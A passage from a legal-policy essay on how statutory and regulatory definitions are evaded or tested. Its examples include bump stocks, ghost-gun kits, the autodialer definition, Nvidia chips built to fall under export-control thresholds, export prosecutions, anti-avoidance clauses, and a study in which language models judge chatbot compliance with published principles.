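ATF's reversal may also have prevented a new law banning bump stocks. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned in 2018 that the rule rested on "a dubious analysis" and that only legislation would work. Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority but wrote separately that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He still thought the text was clear, and said that Congress could amend it. He suggested that Congress might already have done so if ATF had kept to its earlier position. That is plausible, since legislators don't have to vote on banning a product that a rule already bans, but it can't be proved. The bills of 2021 and 2023 stalled while the rule was under challenge, and Congress might never have passed one anyway.

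The ruling interprets a federal statute and does not affect state bans, though legislatures can repeal those. A new member of Florida's legislature is proposing to repeal that state's ban in 2027, according to *Incoming Florida Lawmaker Wants to End Bump Stock Ban* (Knighton, 2026), an article on a gun-rights site.

### A pistol in a box

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to hold a licence, check buyers' backgrounds and keep sales records, and requires makers to put serial numbers on their guns. It defines a firearm as "any weapon (including a starter gun)" that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also counts the "frame or receiver" of such a weapon, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm by itself.

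In 1968 few people could make a reliable gun at home. Companies later began selling kits of nearly finished parts, and some skipped the serial numbers and background checks on the theory that a kit isn't a firearm. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, but the traces almost always failed. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that covered kits and unfinished frames if a buyer could readily complete them.

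In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion focused on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos.

Gorsuch used linguistics to explain how a box of parts can be a weapon. "Weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for something people make, and speakers tend to choose such words by what a thing is for. They often use them before the thing is finished, if its purpose is obvious. An author might ask a friend to read her "novel" when it is still a draft, and people call an IKEA product a "table" when it is still in pieces. The statute supported this usage because it calls a starter gun a weapon, although starter guns normally fire only blanks. A person with no special knowledge can convert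 a starter gun to fire bullets in less than an hour. The Court used that conversion as a measure of "readily" and found that the kit easily met it.

The unfinished frame was a harder case. Polymer80's frame needed a few plastic tabs removed and some holes drilled, which a novice could do in minutes. But Congress wrote "readily be converted" only into the clause on weapons, so the kit sellers argued that a frame must be complete to be covered. Gorsuch replied that "frame" is an artifact noun too, and that the Act requires a serial number on the "frame or receiver" even of a silencer, which has no frame in the usual sense.

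Thomas, now in dissent, had a good argument from history. The 1938 law that this Act replaced had covered "any part or parts" of a gun, and in 1968 Congress narrowed this to the frame or receiver. That suggests legislators thought about parts and chose to regulate few of them, but it doesn't settle how complete a frame has to be. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity to Rein* adds that Congress had repeatedly refused to cover kits expressly.

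The sellers challenged the whole rule before ATF could enforce it, arguing that no kit could ever be a weapon and no unfinished frame could ever be a frame. One clear counterexample to each claim was enough to defeat them. Gorsuch wrote that at some point a kit is too incomplete to be a weapon, and compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand, but he didn't say where that point is. He also left open whether ATF may consider the tools and instructions that come with a part, which it had not done before 2022.

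That question went back to the lower courts. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held key parts of the rule void for vagueness, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expense and expertise, to decide whether someone can "readily" complete a part. O'Connor found that a maker can't tell from these factors when a piece of plastic becomes a firearm. He also held that the rule violates the Second Amendment because it conflicts with a colonial tradition of home gunsmithing, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*.

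Congress itself chose the word "readily", so if the word is too vague even with eight factors to explain it, the statute alone seems no clearer. According to TechSpot, O'Connor's order protects the company Defense Distributed and the "current or future members" of the Second Amendment Foundation. A gun maker might therefore gain the order's protection just by joining the foundation.

### A comma and a number generator

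Facebook kept texting Noah Duguid to warn him that someone had logged in to his account, though he didn't have one. He couldn't get the texts to stop, so he sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls and texts from an "automatic telephone dialing system". The Act defines this as equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called", followed by a comma and the words "using a random or sequential number generator". The equipment must also be able to dial the numbers.

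Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them, but it didn't use a number generator. Duguid therefore had a case only if the phrase after the comma applied to "produce" and not to "store".

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), all nine justices ruled for Facebook. Sotomayor wrote that a phrase at the end of a list normally applies to the whole list. "Store" and "produce" also share an object, "telephone numbers to be called", and the comma sets the final phrase apart from both verbs. Congress was worried about machines that reached emergency lines by dialling at random, or tied up all of a business's lines by dialling in sequence. Duguid's reading, by contrast, would have covered virtually every modern mobile phone.

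Duguid objected that number generators were a "senescent technology", so a definition that depended on them would soon be useless. Sotomayor answered that this might be true, but the Court couldn't rewrite the Act to update it. Alito agreed with the result but thought the majority had treated a grammatical tendency too much like a rule. Crews (2021) argues in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon* that Alito was right. The result would probably have been the same without the grammatical argument, because few judges would accept a reading that made everyone's phone an autodialer.

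Before the ruling, several federal appeals courts had treated any system that could store numbers as an autodialer, according to Law360's *New TCPA Rulings Suggest Shorter Life For Autodialer Suits* (2021). Afterwards, plaintiffs' lawyers relied on the Court's seventh footnote, which suggested that a machine might use a generator to choose the order in which it calls numbers from an existing list. Many modern dialers could meet that description. Manatt's *Post-Facebook v. Duguid Litigation Roundup (UPDATED)* found that trial court results were mixed, but defendants mostly did well and judges kept rejecting the footnote argument.

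In November 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held in *Borden v. eFinancial* that an autodialer must generate the telephone numbers it calls. Calling from an existing list doesn't count, even if the machine sorts the list at random (Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2022)). The judges criticized the plaintiff's "myopic focus on a single sentence in a footnote" (quoted in Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Further Narrows the Meaning of ATDS Under the Telephone*).

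TCPAWorld's *QUICK KILL* (2026), a post on an industry law blog, points out that the *Borden* test is narrower than the Supreme Court's, which covers equipment that uses a generator either to store or to produce numbers. The post describes a March 2026 case in which a man complained of 97 autodialed calls and texts, and his claim failed under *Borden*. Companies usually call from lists because they want to reach particular people, such as customers or debtors, so the restriction on autodialers covers little of what they now do. A separate ban on prerecorded voices survives, as Shanor notes in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*.

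### Why the bump stock escaped and the kit did not

Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett voted against ATF on bump stocks and, nine months later, for it on gun kits. Each of the other five justices voted for the same side in both cases, so the reasons these four voted differently explain the different outcomes.

The cases differ mostly because of the statutes' wording. The autodialer definition names a component that companies could do without. The machine-gun definition names the trigger, which a bump stock doesn't change. "Weapon" describes what a thing is for, and a seller can hardly design that purpose away when it is why people buy the product. The EU AI Act's test of whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs is closer to the first two definitions. Still, Congress seems to have chosen "function" in 1934 to cover triggers that people push as well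 as pull, and the majority tied the word to the movement of a lever. Definitions based on mechanism also have an advantage, because anyone can take a rifle apart and check, while there is no similar way to check whether a half-finished frame is finished enough.

Each losing side also had to defend an awkward consequence of its reading. Duguid's reading covered ordinary phones, and ATF's reading of "single function" seemed to cover ordinary rifles. The kit sellers argued that a weapon needed a fully working frame, which meant that a gun complete except for one easily added screw would not be a weapon.

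ATF's record helped the agency in the kit case as much as it had hurt the agency over bump stocks. ATF had treated some unfinished frames as frames for decades, and the sellers' lawyer said he had no "quarrel" with that practice. Gorsuch cited *Loper Bright*, which ended strong deference to agencies, to show that an agency's consistent view can still be evidence of what a law means. Thomas replied, correctly, that the 2022 rule was new in important ways. But the Court only had to decide whether any unfinished frame could count, and ATF's position on that had never changed. In *Duguid* the Justice Department argued on Facebook's side.

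Criminal penalties don't fully explain how strictly the Court read each definition. The appeals court in Cargill's case had relied partly on lenity, but the Supreme Court found the text clear without it. Violating the gun-kit rule can also lead to prison, but the Court refused to apply lenity in that case. *Duguid* was a civil lawsuit, yet the Court read the definition of an autodialer as strictly as it later read the definition of a machine gun.

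Kavanaugh, who joined the majority on kits, was more concerned with the penalties. He wrote separately that the line between a kit and a firearm is "not entirely clear", but he was reassured that the Act punishes violations of the licensing, record-keeping and serial-number rules only if they are wilful, meaning that the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. For background checks, the government need only prove that the seller knew the facts, even if the seller didn't know the conduct was unlawful. The government's lawyer told the Court that it would "likely" not charge someone who didn't know that the law applied, and Kavanaugh wrote that he expected it not to. If it does, he suggested, the defendant may be able to argue that the law gave no fair notice.

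## Export controls on AI chips

American export rules define an AI chip mostly by numerical thresholds, so classifying one rarely depends on what a word means. Chipmakers have responded with products that fall just below the thresholds, and disputes have shifted to how buyers use the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides who gets a licence. From 2022 until January 2026, it denied licences by default for advanced chips going to China.

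### The arithmetic behind three Nvidia chips

The main measure is total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Multiplying by bit length stops a maker from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. Nvidia's H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 296 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a score of 2,368. The H100, Nvidia's flagship when the controls began, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 15,824.

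Under the October 2022 rule, a chip was controlled if it scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the controls by changing only one. It cut the link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processing performance unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

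In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added performance density, the score divided by the silicon's area in square millimetres. The new top tier covered data-centre chips that scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Without a density limit, a buyer could have wired together many small chips that each scored under 4,800. A lower tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2, and exporters had at least to notify BIS before shipping those chips.

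| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Under the 600 limit in 2022, far over the 4,800 limit in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Under both 2,400 and 3.2 in 2023 |

The H20 would have fallen into the lower tier if its score had reached 2,400, or if its piece of silicon had been 9 per cent smaller, which would have raised its density to 3.2. Nvidia therefore had a reason to sell a large chip with most of its computing power disabled.

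The H800 is a clear case of creative compliance, since it kept all the processing power that the controls were meant to deny China. The H20 is harder to criticise, because it had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, and a government that publishes a limit presumably accepts products below it. But the limits didn't cover how fast a chip can read its own memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model (inference). IFP puts the H20 about 20 per cent ahead of the banned H100 at inference. BIS already controlled the fast memory when companies sold it separately, but not when they packaged it with a chip.

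### A legal chip in an illegal supercomputer

The October 2022 rule also restricted uses, and its full title ends with "Supercomputer and Semiconductor End Use" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). An exporter needs a licence to send even fairly ordinary chips to China if it knows they will go into a supercomputer. "Knowledge" here includes being aware of a high probability that they will.

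In April 2025 IFP argued that this rule probably prohibited $16 billion of pending H20 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The regulations define a supercomputer as a computing "system" with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. IFP took the H20's 32-bit speed as 74 trillion operations a second, so 2,703 chips would reach 200 petaflops. The orders were for about 1.33 million chips. To avoid building a supercomputer, the three companies would have had to split the chips among at least 494 separate clusters.

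The arithmetic is sound, but a lawyer for Nvidia could contest two of the inputs. The figure of 74 trillion is for TF32, a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but calculates with only 19 of them. Full 32-bit arithmetic, in which the H20 reaches 44 trillion, seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "single-precision (32-bit)". IFP also measured the space only to the top of the racks, about seven feet. It acknowledges that the definition doesn't specify how much floor space to include or whether cooling equipment counts. The table shows the results of IFP's method for both readings of each input, assuming a 15-foot ceiling for the larger volume.

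| 32-bit speed | Height measured | H20s needed | Space they take up | A supercomputer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 trillion | 7 feet | 2,703 | About 15,300 cubic feet | Yes |
| 44 trillion | 7 feet | 4,546 | About 25,500 cubic feet | Yes |
| 74 trillion | 15 feet | 2,703 | About 32,800 cubic feet | Yes |
| 44 trillion | 15 feet | 4,546 | About 54,700 cubic feet | No |

BIS would have a good answer in a dispute over height, because a note to the definition calculates the 41,600 figure using racks 6.5 feet tall. The choice of number format matters more. IFP thinks DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, probably breached the same rule with the 2,048 H800s it used to train its V3 model. Those chips total about 1,000 petaflops in TF32 but only about 137 in full 32-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek's cluster may not have met the definition of a supercomputer.

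A buyer could also argue that hundreds of servers answering different customers' questions aren't one "system". The H20 suits that kind of work. BIS could respond by asking how the servers were connected, citing another note that describes a typical supercomputer as having "thousands of closely coupled compute cores".

The orders would still have looked suspicious. Even at 44 trillion, the companies would have needed 294 separate clusters, and AI companies generally prefer one large cluster to many small ones. IFP's evidence about past use is weaker. Tencent's published code mentions H20s in connection with its Hunyuan-Large model, but the instructions cover only fine-tuning, the last part of training. IFP calculated that training the whole model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, while DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months.

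### The notice to Nvidia

BIS can require a licence without winning any of these arguments. It does this by individually notifying a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use. Shortly after IFP published a recommendation to send one for the H20, Nvidia disclosed that the government had done so.

IFP's editors describe the notice as a statement to Nvidia that H20 exports violate the supercomputer rule. In its own filing, Nvidia said only that the licence requirement addressed the risk that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. The difference matters because about a million H20s were already there. A finding that such exports broke the rule would cast doubt on those earlier sales, while a warning about risk applies only to later ones.

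A notice ends the dispute over the definition for the company that receives it on the day it arrives, and it gives competitors no new numerical threshold to design around. It binds only the recipient, who has little chance of challenging it. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so the end of *Chevron* deference helps exporters less than it helps other regulated companies.

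The government soon changed course. In July 2025 Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences for the H20, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Neither the chip nor the definition of a supercomputer had changed since April. If BIS ever accuses another exporter of selling chips for a Chinese supercomputer, that company will almost certainly cite this reversal in its defence.

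### Limits drawn around existing products

On 15 January 2026 BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limits as a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS had not measured memory bandwidth in the rules that applied when Nvidia designed the H20.

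Nvidia's H200 scores 15,824, the same as the H100, with a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, which is under the processing limit by less than 1 per cent, with a bandwidth of 6,000. BIS set these limits to fit chips that already existed, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed new chips to comply.

A 25 per cent import tariff, announced the day before, is defined even more closely around specific products. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives the tariff's two bands. The first covers chips with processing performance of 14,000 to 17,500 and bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000, and the second covers chips with processing performance of 20,800 to 21,100 and bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, finds that only the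 H200 and the MI325X both qualify for the relaxed policy and are subject to the tariff.

Narrow bands normally encourage chipmakers to redesign their chips, and a new chip that scored 18,000 would owe no tariff. But it couldn't benefit from the relaxed policy, because a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This simple condition would have been useful in 2022, because it excludes chips designed specially for China, as the H800 and H20 were.

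Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter stated. The laboratory can have no financial ties to the exporter or the buyer. This rule provides a tester both sides can trust, which the INF Treaty lacked despite its precise limit on missile range. According to CNAS, the test may also be meant to let the government collect its share as an import tariff, since chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing. That may get around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

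The other conditions are much harder to check than the chip itself, which a laboratory can measure. The total processing performance of the chips an exporter sends to China must stay below half that of the chips it has shipped to American customers, which CNAS estimates would allow up to 850,000 H200s. The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. CNAS doubts that anyone can credibly certify this, since the head of TSMC, which makes the chips, had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand.

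CNAS also regards the rule as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint", because officials can still approve chips above the limits. This makes the thresholds less useful to anyone who wants to hold the government to them.

### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them, by buying them through a subsidiary abroad or renting time on someone else's.

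The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states its position on subsidiaries in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters already need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The January policy doesn't help such a subsidiary. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent, for which BIS would still presume that a licence should be refused. So a Chinese group might get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but not in Singapore.

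The test depends on where a company has its headquarters, which the company can move. Under the November rule, data centres must also look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those countries, which is a broader category. If a Chinese investor owned 40 per cent of a firm run from Singapore, the check should reveal it, but the stake wouldn't obviously trigger the licence requirement.

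Renting is more difficult, because BIS had long taken the view that remote access to a cloud service isn't in itself an "export". That is a natural reading, since nothing crosses a border except data. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to cloud services. The November rule gets most of the way there without redefining "export". It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The regulated act is still the movement of hardware. (The rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence".)

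According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million in combined processing performance, which takes 759 H100s. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which the firm describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company with 700 H100s at each of three sites has about 11.1 million at each, so it exceeds the threshold only if the sites are linked. Its lawyers would argue that linked sites must do all three of those things, and its engineers could probably arrange for the sites to do only two.

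The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers later, by treating the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. The export regulations define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS would have a stronger argument than an owner who claimed that nothing was transferred because the chips stayed in place. A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

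The most tempting loophole is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. ByteDance, a social media company, also builds large AI models. BIS reasons that recommender systems don't pose the same national security threat. That may be true of the software, but the chips that choose a user's next video can also be used overnight to train a language model. A model that chats with shoppers about what to buy could plausibly count as either a recommender system or a language model.

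Morrison Foerster also warns that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about whether past rentals were legal. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A company accused over a 2025 deal would quote that phrase to argue that the earlier controls didn't cover it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. If a court considers how far to defer to BIS's reading, their role would not support a claim that the reading reflects the bureau's own expertise.

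### Seagate and the "major component"

Exporters can owe a large penalty for misreading a rule, as Seagate did after selling hard disk drives to Huawei, a Chinese technology company. BIS had restricted American exports to Huawei in 2019. In August 2020 it extended the restriction to some foreign-made goods through a foreign direct product rule. The rule applied when an exporter knew that a listed Huawei company was involved. The exporter then needed a licence for goods made in a foreign plant if the plant, or a "major component" of it, was the direct product of certain American technology.

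Seagate's two competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate continued, and an executive told an industry conference that the company saw no particular restriction on doing so. By September 2021, Seagate had sent Huawei 7,420,496 drives worth about $1.1 billion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023). BIS counted 429 violations and imposed a penalty of more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales.

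The dispute was about how much of the manufacturing process the rule covered. The law firm Husch Blackwell quotes BIS's charge that Seagate had wrongly looked at "only the last stage of its HDD manufacturing process rather than the entire process". Earlier in the process, Seagate's plants inspected surfaces with a laser system and used machines to etch and coat them. All of this equipment came from American technology, and BIS called it "essential, i.e. a major component".

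The regulation defined a "major component" as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. That definition isn't limited to the last stage of production, and it comes close to naming the laser system. Seagate would have had a decent argument if "major" had carried its everyday meaning of large or important, since an inspection machine is a small part of a factory.

When Seagate settled, its chief executive, Dave Mosley, said the company had believed it was complying with the export laws when it made the sales, but the settlement required it to admit the conduct. That belief was more plausible in September 2020 than later, because in January 2021 the equipment's manufacturer told Seagate that US controls applied to the machines. Shortly afterwards, Huawei ordered another two million drives. An honest mistake isn't a defence to a civil export penalty, though it can affect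 the amount. Because Seagate settled, no court ruled on how far "major component" extends.

### Intent in the criminal cases

A prosecutor has to show that the defendant broke the export rules wilfully, so an honest misreading can be a defence to a criminal charge. A defendant who hid the facts that the rule depends on would find it hard to use that defence.

In *United States of America v. Bence Horvath* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, prosecutors alleged that Horvath, who was believed to live in Spain, had tried to buy American two-way radios for Russia. When a seller asked who would use them, he answered that "the end user is the Moscow Police". The seller refused. He later tried again, this time saying the radios were going to Spain.

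Horvath asked the court to dismiss the charges. The regulation exempted exports to certain civil users in Russia, and he argued that the alleged facts put his buyers within that exemption. He also complained that the indictment didn't identify any users. Judge John Bates pointed out that these claims were inconsistent, because an indictment that doesn't identify the users can't show that they were exempt. Horvath also argued that the seller had the duty to get the licence. Bates replied that everyone in an export transaction must comply with the rules, and that Horvath had allegedly concealed what the seller needed to know.

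The February 2025 ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not prove anything against Horvath. It does show why an exemption that depends on the end user is hard to rely on for anyone who has disguised the end user, since a person who thought his customers were exempt would have had every reason to name them.

In the Houston case, prosecutors announced charges in December 2025 against Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong over what the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes as a scheme to move Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. A third man, Alan Hao Hsu, had already pleaded guilty to his part in exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of the chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to the complaint against Gong, his workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a non-existent company, SANDKYAN, and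 the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported.

Nobody disputes that the rules covered these chips, but a change in White House policy complicated the prosecution. Hours after prosecutors announced the charges, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Gong's and Yuan's trial was due to begin in June 2026. That month Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material on the policy change, because he regarded the president and the Justice Department as one arm of government. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that Hoyt had indicated he would dismiss the case if prosecutors didn't comply.

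The defence's argument looks legally weak. Exporters needed a licence for both chips in 2025, and they still need one for the H200 under the January rule. A policy announced in December also can't show what either man believed the previous May. The argument may work better on a jury, which might wonder why two men should go to prison for selling China a product that the government now lets Nvidia sell there in return for a share of the proceeds. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such prosecutions, suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer as a witness to explain that the president's comments hadn't changed the policy in force at the time.

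On 15 June Hoyt reversed himself and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). No verdict appears to have followed. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a 1 December round-up, still describes the SANDKYAN labels as a prosecution allegation.

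## Drafting techniques and ways to test a text before it is enacted

A legislature that closes loopholes one at a time is always responding to the last scheme, as US officials were when they revised the limits on AI chips. It can also write a general clause against evasion, or test the draft for gaps before passing it. Tax authorities have the most experience with general clauses. Testing drafts for gaps is newer, and much of the work on it uses language models.

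### General clauses in tax law

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, enacted in 2013, lets the tax authority, HMRC, cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement even if the arrangement satisfies the wording of every specific tax rule. It applies only if a tax advantage is one of the arrangement's main purposes and the arrangement is abusive, meaning that entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even if a judge finds a scheme unreasonable, the taxpayer wins if someone else could reasonably disagree.

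HMRC has the burden of proof and must consult an independent advisory panel before applying the rule. The panel's first opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded employees in gold bullion, similar to the fine wine bonuses that British employers had paid earlier. Most of its later opinions have also favoured HMRC. Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses under the rule can owe a penalty of 60 per cent of the disputed tax. It is hard to know how much avoidance the rule has prevented, because in 2014 the UK also began making users of suspect schemes pay the disputed tax up front.

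In 2010 the US Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine, which courts had developed, into the tax code. Where it applies, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty is 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts, and relying in good faith on an adviser is no defence. The US tax authority used the provision cautiously at first, and until 2022 its examiners needed a senior executive's approval to invoke it. In 2023 a federal trial court in Colorado relied on it to deny the telecoms company Liberty Global the benefit of a deduction of about $2.4 billion.

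The provision covers transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant", but Congress didn't define "relevant". Liberty Global had therefore argued that the provision did not apply to ordinary corporate steps like its own.

The main objection to these clauses is that they cover more cases at the expense of certainty, which companies also said of broad accounting principles. The British test reduces the uncertainty by covering only schemes that nobody could reasonably defend, so it misses those that are merely clever. It would be harder to apply to AI, because few people could say what normal testing of an advanced AI model looks like, whereas tax advisers have a fairly good idea of what a normal transaction looks like.

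### The Digital Markets Act and the AI Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates the largest online platforms. Its anti-circumvention rule, Article 13, bars a company from splitting up its services to stay below the thresholds at which the Act applies. It also bars a platform that the Act already covers from undermining effective compliance with its duties by any means, including contract terms, technical choices and interface design. Unlike the ban on splitting, this second ban depends on the effect of the company's conduct rather than its purpose, so the Commission doesn't have to prove why a company changed its interface.

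There is little evidence yet of how far Article 13 reaches. The Commission issued its first fines under the Act in April 2025, against Apple and Meta, for breaching specific duties. The article's breadth is easier to justify because the Act covers only a few very large companies, which have the resources to ask the Commission what it will accept.

The AI Act, as enacted in 2024, has no general equivalent. Its nearest provision is Article 80(7), which exposes a provider to fines if it misclassified a system as not high-risk "in order to circumvent" the Act's requirements. This covers providers that relied on the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, so it doesn't cover a company that copies a neural network's findings into fixed tables and says the product is not AI. The Commission could invoke the general principle of EU law against abuse of rights, which applies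 if someone meets a rule's formal conditions but defeats its purpose, intending to gain an advantage. But courts have mostly used that principle to take away a benefit, such as a subsidy or a tax refund. Using it to impose a manufacturer's duties on a product outside the definition would extend it considerably.

### Trying the text on its users

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the AI Act's classification rules into an online questionnaire and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched 11 of them classify AI systems from their own work. The other 67 used the tool alone, while it recorded how long they spent on each question and which help pages they opened.

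Participants had trouble with the definitions of "AI system" and "safety component". The AI Act defines "safety component" differently from the EU's machinery rules, so an engineer who knows the older meaning can misclassify a product without noticing. When answering the tool's questions about prohibited uses, several participants thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment. That question involves 20 pieces of legislation.

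The study doesn't report how many systems people classified wrongly. It also tested a paraphrase of the Act. People using the tool had to say whether a system "makes decisions with some autonomy", although Article 3(1) also covers systems that produce only predictions, content or recommendations. Someone testing a draft should use its actual words, because a paraphrase may hide a fault in the draft or introduce a new one.

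Participants opened definitions and worked examples most often, and the researchers recommend an official catalogue of classified systems. Such a catalogue would help people who want to comply, but it would also help lawyers looking for the minimum needed to comply.

Drafters can also test a definition without volunteers by applying it to past disputes. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that an AI model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. One of their test cases is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that argued its algorithm was separate from its database of face data. Under the proposed definitions, the algorithm could be a model, but the product would be a system that includes the database, so a duty on systems would presumably cover both.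 Sun and colleagues accept that Clearview won in some countries and lost in others mostly because of differences in privacy law rather than in definitions.

### Measuring disagreement among model judges

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) directly measured ambiguity in rules for chatbots rather than in statutes. The study adapted 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five language models then judged whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each principle.

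Entropy measures how much the judges disagree. If a share *p* of the judges answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to leave the rule unchanged and tell every judge how to read it, for example narrowly or broadly. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though for one rule only a few of the twelve reading methods helped. A legislature can do something similar with an interpretation clause, as California did when it called for liberal construction of SB 53.

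The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model, prompted with each of the twelve reading methods in turn, acted as twelve judges. A smaller model was given cases the judges had disagreed on, proposed up to ten new wordings a round, and kept the one with the lowest average entropy. In a second version, the researchers trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for changing too much of the text. The best rewordings are shown below, scored on 5,000 conversations that were not used in the rewriting.

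| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other listed rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
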